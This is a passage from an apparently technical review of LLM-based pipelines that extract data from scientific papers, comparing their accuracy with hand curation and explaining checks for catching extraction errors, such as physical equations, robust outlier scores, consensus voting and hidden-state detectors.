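Published scores for complete pipelines range from nearly perfect to about half right. Three of the database projects described earlier compared their output with papers that people had read by hand:

| Pipeline | Model | Hand-read reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTPD, molecular glues | GPT-5 | 98 records from 7 papers | Record F1 0.98 |
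| AutoTPD, PROTACs | GPT-5 | 209 records from 15 papers | Record F1 at least 0.93 |
| Perovskite solar cells | Claude Sonnet 4 | 101 cells from 20 papers | Precision 0.95, recall 0.89 (efficiency only) |
| Electro-optic crystals | GPT-4o | 303 values from 16 papers | Precision 0.51, recall 0.48 |

The projects used different models and papers and counted different things as correct, so these figures don't mean that AutoTPD is twice as good as the electro-optic pipeline.

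### What each score counts

AutoTPD's record F1 measures whether the pipeline found the right experiments. A record counts as found if it matches an expert's record on the five-field key described earlier, even if its measured values are wrong. Rao and colleagues scored the values separately, only in matched records. For PROTACs, 94% of the extracted potency values and 93% of the maximum-degradation values were correct. The experts also ignored figures, because the pipeline can't read them, so finding all 98 molecular-glue records means finding every record in the text and tables.

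The team also checked records that AutoTPD had extracted but the handmade databases lacked. In random samples, 92 of 100 molecular-glue records and 33 of 40 PROTAC records were correct. Because the samples were small, the true shares could plausibly be 85% to 96% for molecular glues and 68% to 91% for PROTACs. At the measured rates, about 14 of the 180 new molecular-glue records and 74 of the 420 new PROTAC records would be wrong.

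The perovskite pipeline's accuracy depends heavily on the field. Shabih and colleagues deliberately favoured precision over completeness, and report precision above 0.9 for every group of fields. Some individual fields fall below that, and many values are missing:

| Field | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Current density | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Voltage | 0.94 | 0.51 |
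| Band gap | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Duration of a processing step | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Layer thickness | 0.90 | 0.13 |

The model extracts most efficiency values but only about one in eight layer thicknesses. The missing voltages also limit error checking, because checking values against the efficiency formula requires all four quantities. These scores describe the model's output before the pipeline deletes suspicious values, so the published data should have higher precision and somewhat lower recall.

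The electro-optic pipeline had the strictest test. Manoj and colleagues required the whole entry to match, including the tensor component and whether the crystal was free to deform, so a correct number in the wrong field counted as an error. The pipeline's gate stops some of these errors, but more than a quarter of the values it accepted from three benchmark papers were still defective.

The electro-optic project's sources are also harder to read. Measurements of Pockels coefficients are spread over five decades of papers in at least three notations, and some of the older papers exist only as scans. Nearly all of AutoTPD's papers date from 2014 or later, and it receives them as XML, which marks where each table cell begins and ends, so it doesn't need to convert the main text from PDF. The electro-optic project also used the oldest model in the table, so we can't tell from the scores how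 much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the papers.

In a trial, giving the electro-optic model images of the pages raised recall from 0.37 to 0.43 but lowered precision from 0.46 to 0.38. F1 was almost unchanged at about 0.4, and the team rejected the change.

### Handmade databases are accurate but incomplete

Rao and colleagues scored two handmade databases, MolGlueDB and PROTAC-DB, against the same expert records. Where a database record matched an expert's record on compound, target and recruiter, its other entries were usually right, with a precision of 0.96 for MolGlueDB and 0.92 for PROTAC-DB. But many records were missing:

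| Source | Molecular-glue records found | PROTAC records found |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade database | 25 of 98 | 101 of 209 |
| AutoTPD | 98 of 98 | 180 of 209 |

These counts give the handmade databases recalls of 26% and 48%. The paper's main text reports 32% and 62%, probably because it averages over papers instead of pooling the records. Counting as matches the 11 MolGlueDB records that failed to match because of an "Unknown" recruiter would raise the database's recall to 37%.

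The comparison favours AutoTPD in one respect, because it gives curators no credit for values they read off graphs. Rao and colleagues suggest that curators may favour the most active compounds. If so, a manually curated database would contain reliable values but make these compounds look more effective than they usually are.

### Extraction for systematic reviews

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question and records the same information about each one. Much of this information requires judgement, such as whether a study tested its method properly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) asked four models to extract 22 variables from 91 papers about AI for brain scans. After some standardising of abbreviations and number formats, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched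 the experts' entry exactly.

The simple variables, such as the type of AI, have a few fixed values. The medium ones require finding a name or category in the text. The complex ones require information from several sections or expert judgement.

| Model | All variables | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.4% | 89.3% | 63.3% | 15.5% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 52.1% | 88.9% | 54.9% | 12.2% |
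| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% | 92.9% | 52.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.5% | 89.6% | 47.0% | 2.7% |

Each model received the paper as plain text, without figures or the original table layout, and answered a single prompt with its extended reasoning mode off. A pipeline that lets the model reason or check its work might therefore score higher.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* reports much higher scores with older models. On 536 papers about simulated COVID-19 epidemics, GPT-4.1 scored 77.95% and GPT-5 scored 81.67%. About half of the 21 fields were yes/no questions, and the scoring gave partial credit. If a paper used three methods to evaluate its simulation and the model listed two, it got 0.67 for that field, whereas exact matching would have given it zero. Accuracy on individual fields still ranged from 32.4% to 100%.

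Medical trials show a similar difference between descriptions and results. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, used 36 studies from a Japanese guideline on sepsis. They published in 2026 but ran the extraction in mid-2024, so the models are now historical:

| Model | Background fields without error | Outcome fields without error |
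|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |

Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A background field, such as the description of the patients, counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was right, while an outcome field, such as the number of deaths, had to be entirely right. Most outcome errors were missing values, and on average 10% or less were invented values.

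Asking the models to review their own answers had mixed effects. In the first of three sessions, self-review reduced Gemini's errors in the 208 outcome fields from about 142 to 80, but ChatGPT-4o's rose from 77 to 91 and Claude's from 31 to 47. The increases may be due to chance, because the models often gave different answers when Oami and colleagues repeated the task. Depending on the model, only 45% to 66% of outcome answers were consistent across the sessions.

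### Right answers that scored zero

In the neuroimaging comparison, all four models scored 0% on one variable, the main performance result of each paper. The scoring counted an answer as wrong if, for example, the experts had written 0.94 and the model 94%, or the experts had listed one result and the model several. When Sulaimanov and colleagues compared the answers by meaning instead, the models were right for 89.0% to 97.8% of the papers.

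Scoring this variable by meaning would add 4.0 to 4.4 points to each model's overall accuracy, since it is one of 22 variables. It is also one of only seven complex variables, so the change would add at least 12.7 points to each model's accuracy on those. GPT-5.2's score on complex variables would rise from 2.7% to more than 15%.

Some of the other low scores probably have similar causes. The models gave the correct publication year for 99% to 100% of papers but the correct journal name for only 29% to 34%, even though the name is about as easy to find. They agreed with the experts in only 3% to 32% of cases on whether a paper clearly explained how it had divided its data into training and test sets. This was a yes-or-no question, and random guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the models were probably applying a different standard or using different labels from the experts.

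Other low scores do look like the result of extraction errors. Accuracy on sample size ranged from 4.4% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Gemini. Sulaimanov and colleagues attribute this range to how well the models distinguished the size of the main patient group from other numbers in the paper. Even if the performance variable were corrected, accuracy would still be far lower on the complex variables than on the simple ones.

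AutoTPD's score depends just as much on the matching rule. For the same output, its F1 for molecular glues falls from 0.98 to 0.08 when names must be identical.

Matching by meaning also requires judging which entries count as the same. Shabih and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether differing text entries in the perovskite data were equivalent. It was right on 97% of 43 difficult examples, which is accurate enough to compare pipelines that differ widely but not to measure an error rate of 1% or 2%. People also disagree about such judgements. In the sepsis study, two reviewers agreed in only 76% to 87% of cases on whether an outcome answer contained an error.

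### How test papers and prompts affect the score

Teams often remove difficult material before they measure accuracy. Oami and colleagues excluded scans that were too poor to convert to text, and all the neuroimaging papers were modern PDFs with readable text. In the alloy project described earlier, the team removed implausible lattice constants before drawing its test sample. These exclusions can be sensible, but the resulting score applies only to the material that remains.

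The perovskite test may also favour papers that are easy to read. Half of the 30 papers behind its test and development sets came from a group where at least two experts had agreed exactly on the number of solar cells and their four main measurements. Papers clear enough for experts to agree on are probably easier for a model too. The lead author annotated the other half to cover more kinds of cell. The experts had started from entries filled in by an early version of the pipeline, which may have biased the reference data towards the model's answers.

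Small samples add uncertainty because errors cluster by paper. Of the 29 records AutoTPD missed in the random sample of 15 PROTAC papers, 24 came from the paper with the dense supplementary table. Measured recall would have been much lower if the sample had included two more papers like it.

Tuning prompts on the test papers can raise a pipeline's accuracy on those papers more than on new ones. Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, tested GPT-4 in early 2024 on 60 items from ten COVID-19 modelling papers. They revised the prompts after seeing the answers, writing as many as seven versions, and accuracy on the same ten papers rose from 43.3% to 71.7%. A test on new papers would be needed to tell how much of that gain came from instructions that suited only these ten.

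AutoTPD's molecular-glue score has the same weakness, but the team never used the 15 PROTAC papers for tuning. The PROTAC score of 0.93 is therefore a better guide to performance on new papers than the molecular-glue score of 0.98, although the two classes of compound may also differ in difficulty.

### Would newer models do better?

All of these pipelines and comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger ones, so the scores are outdated estimates of what a pipeline could achieve now. The choice of model can make a large difference. For example, the dark-matter agent succeeded about six times as often with Claude Fable 5 as with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

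But newer models don't improve every extraction task equally. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added less than four points in the disease-model review. On perovskite efficiencies, GPT-5 had the same precision as Claude Sonnet 4, which is a few months older, but its recall was 0.60, compared with 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4. A stronger model also can't extract data from papers it isn't given, and it would still score zero on a variable if the answer is formatted differently in the reference data.

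### How often do people make mistakes?

Human extractors make mistakes too, and a gold standard usually comes from several people checking each other's work, so it doesn't represent ordinary manual extraction. Each person's extractions before that checking are a better comparison for a single reader.

Disagreement between two people sets a minimum for their error rate. Whenever they give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so

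average error rate ≥ (1 − agreement) / 2.

In the disease-model study, pairs of trained reviewers agreed on 74% of entries on average, so the average reviewer was wrong on at least 13%. GPT-5 differed from the final reference by about 18%. It was not clearly better or worse than one reviewer, particularly because it received partial credit and 13% is only a minimum. The same reviewers also produced the reference, with a third person settling their disagreements, which probably favours the reviewers in this comparison.

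Having two people check the data reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Two teams found some of the remaining errors when their model's answer repeatedly differed from the agreed human answer, and the paper showed that the model was right.

| Who extracted the data | What the team found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, disease models | Pairs agreed on 74% of entries | At least 13% |
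| One researcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues | Pairs disagreed on 17 of 60 items | At least 14% |
| Two researchers after settling differences, Mahmoudi and colleagues | 4 of 60 agreed answers were wrong | At least 7% |
| Two experts after settling differences, Rao and colleagues | About 5% of records needed revision | About 5% or more |

The figures for two people are also minimums, because neither team would have noticed an error that both the people and the model made. These figures come from small tests by skilled researchers, so they are only a rough guide to double extraction in general.

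Both people and models have more trouble with judgements than with plain facts. Mahmoudi and colleagues' two researchers disagreed on 6 of 30 items about a study's basic set-up and on 11 of 30 about how it modelled human behaviour. After all the prompt revisions, GPT-4 got 28 of the 30 set-up items right but only 15 of the 30 about behaviour. By the fourth version of the prompts, it did better than the average researcher on the set-up items, but it never did as well as the average researcher on behaviour.

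Larger handmade datasets also have errors. In the older perovskite database, 17.8% of 40,640 entries don't satisfy the efficiency formula. Curators often entered averages over several cells, which need not satisfy the formula exactly, so some of these mismatches aren't copying mistakes. The pipeline's 0.4% failure rate isn't a fair comparison because the pipeline discards entries that fail this test.

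Sulaimanov and colleagues cite a finding that up to 67% of meta-analyses contain extraction errors. This percentage can't be compared with a model's error rate per field, because a meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and an error in any one of them counts. If the data from each study had a 5% chance of containing an error, and errors were independent, 64% of meta-analyses with 20 studies would contain at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

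The most direct comparison is a test by Gartlehner and colleagues, cited in the disease-model study. Across 63 studies, people extracted data with 89% accuracy on their own and 91% accuracy with help from Claude. According to Sulaimanov and colleagues, AI assistance also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The time saved is the more convincing benefit, because the difference in accuracy is small and the test used versions of Claude from 2023 and 2024.

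AutoTPD differs from expert curation much more in cost than in accuracy. For each paper, two experts each needed two to three hours, plus about an hour to settle disagreements, while the pipeline cost about 18 cents. Its new molecular-glue records had an 8% error rate, not far above the 5% the team found in the experts' records. Its new PROTAC records had a 17.5% error rate, so individual records still need checking before anyone relies on them.

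## Which checks catch which errors?

No single check detects every kind of error, so Manoj and colleagues arrange theirs in five layers and run the cheapest first.

| Layer | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and provenance | One record and its source text | Malformed records, unsupported numbers, quoted values | Well-formed wrong values |
| Physical rules | One record, or several values from one paper | Impossible values, forbidden labels, many unit errors | Errors smaller than the measurement uncertainty |
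| Agreement between sources | At least three reports of the same quantity | Random errors, shifts by a power of ten | Wrong values copied into most of the reports |
| Model-based audit | A prediction model and data on similar materials | Values that don't fit the pattern, even if reported once | The difference between an error and a real exception |
| Human review | A person and the stored provenance | Whatever the source can settle | Anything there is no time to check |

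### Does the record match its source?

In the first layer, code checks that the label is on an approved list, that the unit has the right dimension and that the required conditions are present. It also looks for the number in the stored snippet and compares the record's text field with its numeric field. These checks use little enough compute to run on every record, but they miss errors such as a conductivity value that the reader agent took from the wrong row.

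The electro-optic pipeline's gate combines checks of this kind with one physical rule. In the latest run, it stopped 402 of 816 candidate values, but not all of them were errors. It stopped 137 of them partly or wholly because they described a property outside the database's scope, such as a vibration frequency.

### Laws that a value has to obey

A physical rule can expose a wrong value even if only one paper reports the quantity. Some rules set hard limits. For example, a battery electrode can't store more charge than its active material can hold. Manoj and colleagues reject values beyond a hard limit, but they only set aside values outside a property's usual range, because an unusual value may be a discovery.

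Crystal symmetry provides another hard rule. In zinc blende crystals, such as gallium arsenide and indium phosphide, only the Pockels coefficient r₄₁ and two others equal to it can be nonzero. An r₁₁ value for indium phosphide must therefore be a mistake. The rule stopped 20 values in the latest run. But the allowed labels depend on the crystal's phase and on how the researchers chose the axes, so a program should hold an apparent violation if the paper doesn't state the phase and axes.

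The most powerful physical checks use equations that connect several measured quantities, as the efficiency formula does for solar cells. Write the equation so that a certain expression g is zero for the true values. With real measurements g is never exactly zero, so the program divides it by its uncertainty σ, which it calculates from the reported uncertainties of the measurements:

z = g / σ.

If z is above 3 or below −3, at least one of the values is probably wrong.

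One such equation exposed one of the scale errors in potassium niobate. It connects two piezoelectric coefficients, e and d, with the crystal's shear stiffness c:

e = 2·d·c.

The pipeline had extracted e = 5.16 C/m² and c = 25 GPa, which imply d = 103 pm/V. The stored value was 10.73 pm/V, about a tenth of that, so the equation both revealed the error and suggested the correction.

To test such equations, Manoj and colleagues took complete sets of measurements for barium titanate and potassium niobate and evaluated 16 equations. They then planted ten errors, one at a time. Eight of them pushed at least one equation beyond the limit of 3. Six of the ten were:

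| Planted error | Largest z, ignoring sign | Equations violated |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 7 read as 1 (780 becomes 180) | 19.2 | 1 |
| Lost factor of ten | 17.9 | 4 |
| Value for a rigidly held crystal stored as one for a free crystal | 8.9 | 1 |
| Digit 9 read as 3 (90 becomes 30) | 5.4 | 3 |
| Value taken from the neighbouring table cell | 1.9 | 0 |
| Value 10% too high | 0.9 | 0 |

The pattern of violations also helps locate the error. The lost factor of ten caused violations in exactly the four equations that contain the affected coefficient.

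Few papers allow a test this thorough. The original researchers had fitted these two sets of measurements to agree with each other, but an ordinary paper may report only one or two of the quantities in an equation.

### What got past the gate

Manoj and colleagues compared the 112 accepted values from three papers with a reference they had made by hand and found 30 defective values, including the scale errors in potassium niobate. Seventeen contradicted the reference, and the other 13 couldn't be right regardless of the reference, for instance because symmetry forbids the label.

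A set of simple checks that need no reference then caught 21 of the 30 defects. The largest gain came from applying the symmetry rule to every crystal class, since the gate had applied it only to zinc blende. Seven of the nine missed defects were correct numbers under a wrong label that symmetry allows. The other two were unit errors for which the pipeline had not correctly extracted the constants needed for the equation.

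The three papers are dense collections of older measurements, and one is a scan, so the 27% defect rate is probably higher than it would be for a typical modern paper.

### Outvoting a wrong value

If several papers report the same quantity under the same conditions, a program can look for values far from the rest. Manoj and colleagues take the base-10 logarithm y of each value and calculate a robust score:

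z = 0.6745 × (y − median) / max(MAD, floor).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their median. The factor 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations. The program flags a value if its score is above 3.5 or below −3.5.

Suppose six papers report the conductivity of the gel electrolyte at 25 °C. One paper gives 0.0012 S/cm, but the pipeline stores it as 0.0012 mS/cm. The median of the six logarithms is 0.060, and the median absolute deviation is 0.057.

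| Stored value (mS/cm) | Logarithm y | y − median | Score z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.000 | −0.060 | −0.71 |
| 1.1 | 0.041 | −0.019 | −0.22 |
| 1.2 | 0.079 | 0.019 | 0.22 |
| 1.3 | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.64 |
| 1.4 | 0.146 | 0.086 | 1.02 |
| 0.0012 | −2.921 | −2.981 | −35.3 |

An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would have missed the error. The wrong value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, so its z-score is only −2.0. With six values, a z-score can't exceed 5/√6 (about 2.04) in magnitude, however wrong a value is.

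The floor prevents false alarms when values are nearly identical. If five papers all report 1.2, the MAD is zero, and without a floor any difference would count as extreme. With the benchmark's floor of 0.03 dex, the program never flags a value within a factor of about 1.4 of the median.

The program can also propose a correction. The wrong value is 2.98 dex below the median, which is close to a whole number of powers of ten. If the difference from the nearest whole number is less than 0.12 dex, the program proposes shifting the value by that many powers, in this case multiplying it by 1,000. It stores the result beside the original:

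```json
{"stored_value": 0.0012, "unit": "mS/cm", "score": -35.3,
 "proposed_value": 1.2, "reason": "3 powers of ten below the median",
 "status": "repair proposed"}
```

A proposed repair can be wrong, because another kind of error may also be close to a whole power of ten. In a synthetic test, described below, 92% of the repairs came within 0.1 dex of the true value. If the program had overwritten the originals, nobody could have undone the other 8%.

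Even a large disagreement doesn't prove that a value is wrong, since the group may mix different conditions. If half the conductivities were measured at 60 °C and the temperatures are missing, the values will form two clusters. Manoj and colleagues therefore also compare the spread of a group with the uncertainties stated in the papers. If the spread is much larger, the first step is to look for a missing condition.

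### Why two reports aren't enough

With only two reports, the median on the logarithmic scale is halfway between them, so the MAD equals each value's distance from the median. The scores are therefore always 0.67 and −0.67, unless the values are so close that the floor applies. For example, the program flags neither 1.2 nor 0.0012 mS/cm, although they differ by a factor of exactly 1,000, which suggests a unit error. Determining which value has any such error requires checking the papers.

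A copied error can even make the method flag the correct values. Suppose one paper misprints the conductivity as 0.0012 mS/cm and three later papers quote it, while two other laboratories measure 1.2 and 1.3 mS/cm. The median of the six values is now 0.0012. The MAD is zero, so the floor applies, and the correct value of 1.2 gets a score of

0.6745 × 3 / 0.03 = 67.

The program flags both correct values and proposes dividing them by 1,000.

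Counting the misprint and its three quotations as one source fixes this. That leaves 0.0012, 1.2 and 1.3, and the score then flags 0.0012. This requires the pipeline to record which values a paper quotes and where they come from. Tracing citations doesn't help if the pipeline misreads the same notation in every paper.

### What a model expects, and what a person can settle

When only one paper reports a quantity, a program can compare the value with those of similar materials. The fourth layer trains a statistical model to predict the property from the material's composition and the measurement conditions. It predicts each value with a version of the model trained without that record, so the model can't memorise an error. The suspicion score is the distance between the stored and predicted values, divided by the typical distance.

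An exceptional material also gets a high score. When Manoj and colleagues ran the audit on 232 accepted electro-optic values, it flagged 20, about half of which were legitimate. Most of these described only the electrons' or the ions' contribution to a coefficient, and the model had compared them with totals. The team therefore uses the audit to decide which values to review, never to delete them.

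In the last layer of checks, a person opens the source. Review takes time, so the program ranks the records by suspicion. It divides each of a record's scores from the physical, agreement and model checks by that check's threshold, and uses the largest result to rank the record.

In the synthetic test, where 15% of records were wrong, reviewing the top 10% of the ranked list found 64% of the errors. The maximum possible was 67%, which would require every reviewed record to be wrong. The ranking is less useful for errors that appear normal on every automatic check, because those are near the bottom of the list.

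### What a synthetic benchmark can support

Nobody knows every error in a real database, so Manoj and colleagues built ten artificial ones to measure how many errors the checks find. Each has 400 imaginary materials and about 1,300 records, and just over half of the materials have only one report. A known formula plus some random variation determines the true values. The researchers corrupted 15% of the records with seven kinds of error and averaged the results over the ten databases.

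| Automatic check | Errors found | Flags that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Equations between quantities | 33% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between sources | 58% | 98% |
| Model-based audit | 72% | 84% |
| All checks, including a range check | 81% | 85% |

At these rates, a database of 1,300 records with 195 errors would get about 186 flags, of which 158 would be justified. Removing every flagged record would leave about 37 errors and reduce the share of wrong records from 15% to 3.3%.

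The checks caught every unit error and nearly all swapped labels, but only 68% of invented values, 57% of misread digits and 55% of values assigned to the wrong material. The last three kinds of error often produce plausible numbers. Checking whether sources agreed caught no errors for materials with one or two reports, but 86% of errors for materials with more than ten.

The benchmark is good evidence for this pattern, but its percentages depend on how the researchers built it. They chose the mix of errors to resemble their own project but did not estimate it from data. They also made the property fairly easy to predict, which favours the model-based audit. Copied errors appeared in only two to four reports of any one material, so correct values often still outnumbered them. The 81% therefore isn't a forecast for a real database. In the audit of the three papers, a different set of checks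 caught 70% of the defects.

The 85% also depends on how common errors are. When only 5% of the records were wrong, 55% of the flags were justified, because there were fewer errors to find and more correct records to flag by mistake. A team that improves its reader agent should therefore also adjust its checks' thresholds.

### Does it help to read the paper again?

Many teams run the extraction several times, or with two models, and trust the answers that agree. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon et al., 2026) tested the two-model version on eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Each model independently extracted 48 fields per study, and a surgeon in training graded the results against a reference made by hand.

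| Grades | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both models fully correct | 315 |
| Both partly correct | 28 |
| Both incorrect | 15 |
| Different grades | 26 |
| Total | 384 |

At least one model was fully correct in 339 fields (88.3%), according to the paper's detailed breakdown. The abstract gives 95.1%, which doesn't match. Both figures overstate the accuracy a team would get, because someone still has to determine which model is right when they differ.

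The accuracy of the answers when the models agree is a more useful measure. Vivekanantha and colleagues counted 342 fields with matching answers that were at least partly correct, and 315 of these (92%) were fully correct. If the models also gave matching answers in all 15 fields that both got wrong, the share would be 88%. Most of the partly correct answers left out a detail such as the range around an average. In an older test, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were 94% accurate when they agreed (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026, *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*).

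The two models' errors were far from independent. GPT-5.2 got 25 fields wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 21 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 1.4 fields (25 × 21 / 384), but both were wrong in 15. We can't tell how often they gave the same wrong answer in those 15 fields, but the same fields were clearly difficult for both.

Two models can make the same mistake if they receive the same damaged text, follow the same ambiguous instruction or read an unusual symbol in its more common sense. Agreement shows that the process is repeatable, but the repeated answer can still be wrong.

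A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each reading gets 10% of values wrong and a program takes the majority of three readings. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two readings are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Now suppose that 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a cause that affects all three readings, such as a missing table header, and only 2 are random. Voting removes nearly all the random errors but none of the shared ones, so about 8.1% of values are still wrong after three times the work.

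Yuan and Ramanathan found almost no benefit from repetition in their dark-matter pipeline. They compared a consensus of three readings with a single reading on 30 papers, most of them with difficult figures, where they expected repetition to help most. The error fell by 0.003 dex, or less than 1%, but the extraction cost three times as much. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The consensus also didn't prevent the pipeline from sometimes switching between data sources, such as a table and a figure, from one run to the next.

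Comparing different sources within a paper was more productive. The pipeline rejects a curve read from a figure if it differs from values stated in the text by more than a factor of 100. This rule rejected 26 curves in the benchmark run with Claude Fable 5, but the researchers didn't measure how many were correct. Misreading an axis affects the values taken from the figure but not those taken from the text, so the two are less likely to contain the same mistake.

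### Consensus over ten runs

Repeating an extraction is better at filtering out values that a model produces only occasionally. *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (Jacobson, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents Elhuyar, a system that repeats each extraction and counts how often each value appears. In the main test, Elhuyar read each paper ten times with GPT-4o-mini and discarded values that appeared fewer than three times. In normal use, it sends values that appear three to five times to a person.

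The test collection had 64 papers on metals exposed to helium radiation, and the question was how large helium bubbles in tungsten become. Fourteen measurements from five papers passed the filter, and the researchers found all 14 correct. But the sample is small. Even if 19% of the values that pass the filter were wrong, a sample of 14 would contain no errors about one time in twenty.

Jacobson and colleagues didn't measure how many correct values the filter discarded. Two of the 14 correct measurements scored only 3 and 5, so a stricter threshold would have removed them too.

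The prompt could also make all ten runs agree on a number that isn't in the paper. It told the model to record "room temperature" as 20 °C and to replace a range with its midpoint. If a paper gives bubble sizes of 2 to 6 nanometres, every run may return 4, giving a consensus score of 10 out of 10. Repeated extraction can't expose this substitution, but searching the paper for the number would.

### Detecting errors from a model's internal state

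Checking whether answers agree uses only the text a model returns. *Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while it writes each word. The paper's system, ReDD, uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, to fill tables and estimates from its hidden states which entries are wrong.

The detector works in three steps:

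1. People, or a group of stronger models, mark 50 extracted entries as right or wrong. Small classifiers, one for each layer of the model that the system uses, learn to estimate the probability of an error from the hidden states.
2. The system runs the classifiers on another 150 marked entries, called the calibration set, to learn which combinations of probabilities are typical of right and wrong entries.
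3. For each new entry, the system works out whether "right", "wrong" or both fit the calibration set. It accepts the entry only if "right" is the only verdict that fits, and otherwise sends it for correction.

The second step allows a mathematical guarantee. For a tolerance α that the user chooses,

P(the true verdict is among those that fit) ≥ 1 − α.

The default α is 0.15, which gives a guarantee of 85%. The guarantee assumes that the calibration entries and the new ones are exchangeable, as if someone had drawn the calibration set at random from a shuffled mix of both. If a team calibrates on recent papers and then processes scans from the 1970s, the guarantee no longer holds. Changing the prompt or model can also invalidate it.

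The guarantee also holds only on average over right and wrong entries, because the calibration step counts them together, although Chao and colleagues present it as a guarantee for wrong entries. If 5% of entries are wrong, a detector that accepted everything would be correct 95% of the time and satisfy the 85% guarantee without catching any errors.

The case for ReDD therefore depends on its measured performance, which is much better than that minimum. The table shows what share of cells were correct before and after correction, and what share of correct cells the system sent for review.

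| Test set | Before | After | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (text generated from tables) | 93.8% | 99.0% | 4.5% |
| Bird (text generated from tables) | 91.7% | 98.8% | 4.8% |
| Galois | 92.6% | 98.8% | 5.2% |
| Filings on medical devices | 90.8% | 98.3% | 4.9% |
| Legal contracts | 81.3% | 97.9% | 7.2% |

According to the paper's summary, errors fell from up to 30% to below 1%. But the 30% is a share of rows, and one bad cell can make a row fail. At the default settings, between 1.0% and 2.1% of cells were still wrong or missing. Chao and colleagues did get below 1% on Spider, with 99.8% accuracy, but this required reviewing 31% of the entries.

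Using repeated sampling instead of hidden states to select entries for correction raised accuracy on Spider only from 93.8% to 94.7%, which suggests that hidden states contain information about errors that is missing from repeated answers.

A team can use this method only with a model whose internal states it can read, which excludes Claude, GPT and Gemini through their ordinary interfaces. The team also has to mark about 200 entries for each new query. None of the test sets consisted of scientific papers, so the method's accuracy on measurements with complicated conditions is unknown.

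### When should a pipeline withhold a value?

Manoj and colleagues follow the rule that no value is better than a wrong one. Whether that is right for a particular value depends on how likely it is to be wrong and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the value is wrong, W the harm from publishing a wrong value and L the harm from losing a correct one. Publishing has an expected harm of p·W, and withholding has an expected harm of (1 − p)·L. Withholding is better when

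p > L / (L + W).

If a wrong value does four times as much harm as a missing one, the pipeline should withhold any value with more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

By this standard, withholding flagged values would have worked well in the audit of the three difficult papers. The simple checks flagged 29 of the 112 accepted values, and 21 of the 29 were defective. Withholding all 29 would have reduced the share of defective values from 27% to 11%, but it would also have removed five correct values.

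Losing a value does more harm when few other measurements exist. Losing a sixth measurement of a common electrolyte hardly matters, but the only measurement of a rare material may be irreplaceable. A pipeline that required three agreeing papers would discard every material that researchers have measured only once. A person should check those records first, since there are no other papers to compare them with.

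Some checks also remove correct but unusual data. A narrow plausibility range removes exceptional materials, and a strict list of labels removes papers with unusual notation. The remaining data may then look more uniform than the literature is.

A strict gate doesn't ensure accuracy either. The electro-optic pipeline had one, yet about half of its answers were wrong, and it missed about half of the hand-checked values. Its recall figure combines values that the gate stopped with values that the reader agent never found, so we can't tell how many of the misses the gate caused.

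A pipeline can limit the loss by holding doubtful values instead of deleting them, as the electro-optic gate does. Manoj and colleagues also suggest giving doubtful values less weight when an analysis must use them before anyone has reviewed them. If a published database marks which values are doubtful, users looking for the highest conductivity can exclude them, while users looking for rarely studied materials can include them and check them against the papers.

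## What do the remaining errors do to results drawn from the data?

How much harm a wrong value does depends on how people use the data. Suppose a table has 1,000 conductivities that average about 1 mS/cm, and an error then makes one typical value 1,000 times too high. The median hardly changes, the mean roughly doubles, and a search for the best electrolyte ranks the erroneous record first.

### How one wrong field changes a pooled average

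The pooled effect in a meta-analysis is usually a weighted average of the studies' results, in which precise studies count for more. The calculation starts from each study's standard deviation (SD), which describes how much individuals differ. The standard error (SE) is the uncertainty of the study's mean. For n people,

SE = SD / √n, and weight = 1 / SE².

Either a standard deviation or a standard error may follow a ± sign, and confusing the two is one of the most common data entry errors, according to *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*. Checks on format, units and provenance all miss this error because the number does appear in the paper.

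Suppose three studies each measure the average improvement of 25 people, with a standard deviation of 10. The pipeline stores the third study's standard error as its standard deviation:

| Study | Effect | Stored SD | Calculated SE | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3, correct | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3, SE stored as SD | 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 6.25 |

With correct data, the pooled effect is 4, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 6.3. The mistake multiplies the third study's weight by 25, which raises the pooled effect to 7.6 and narrows the interval to 6.8 to 8.3, so the wrong result looks more certain than the correct one.

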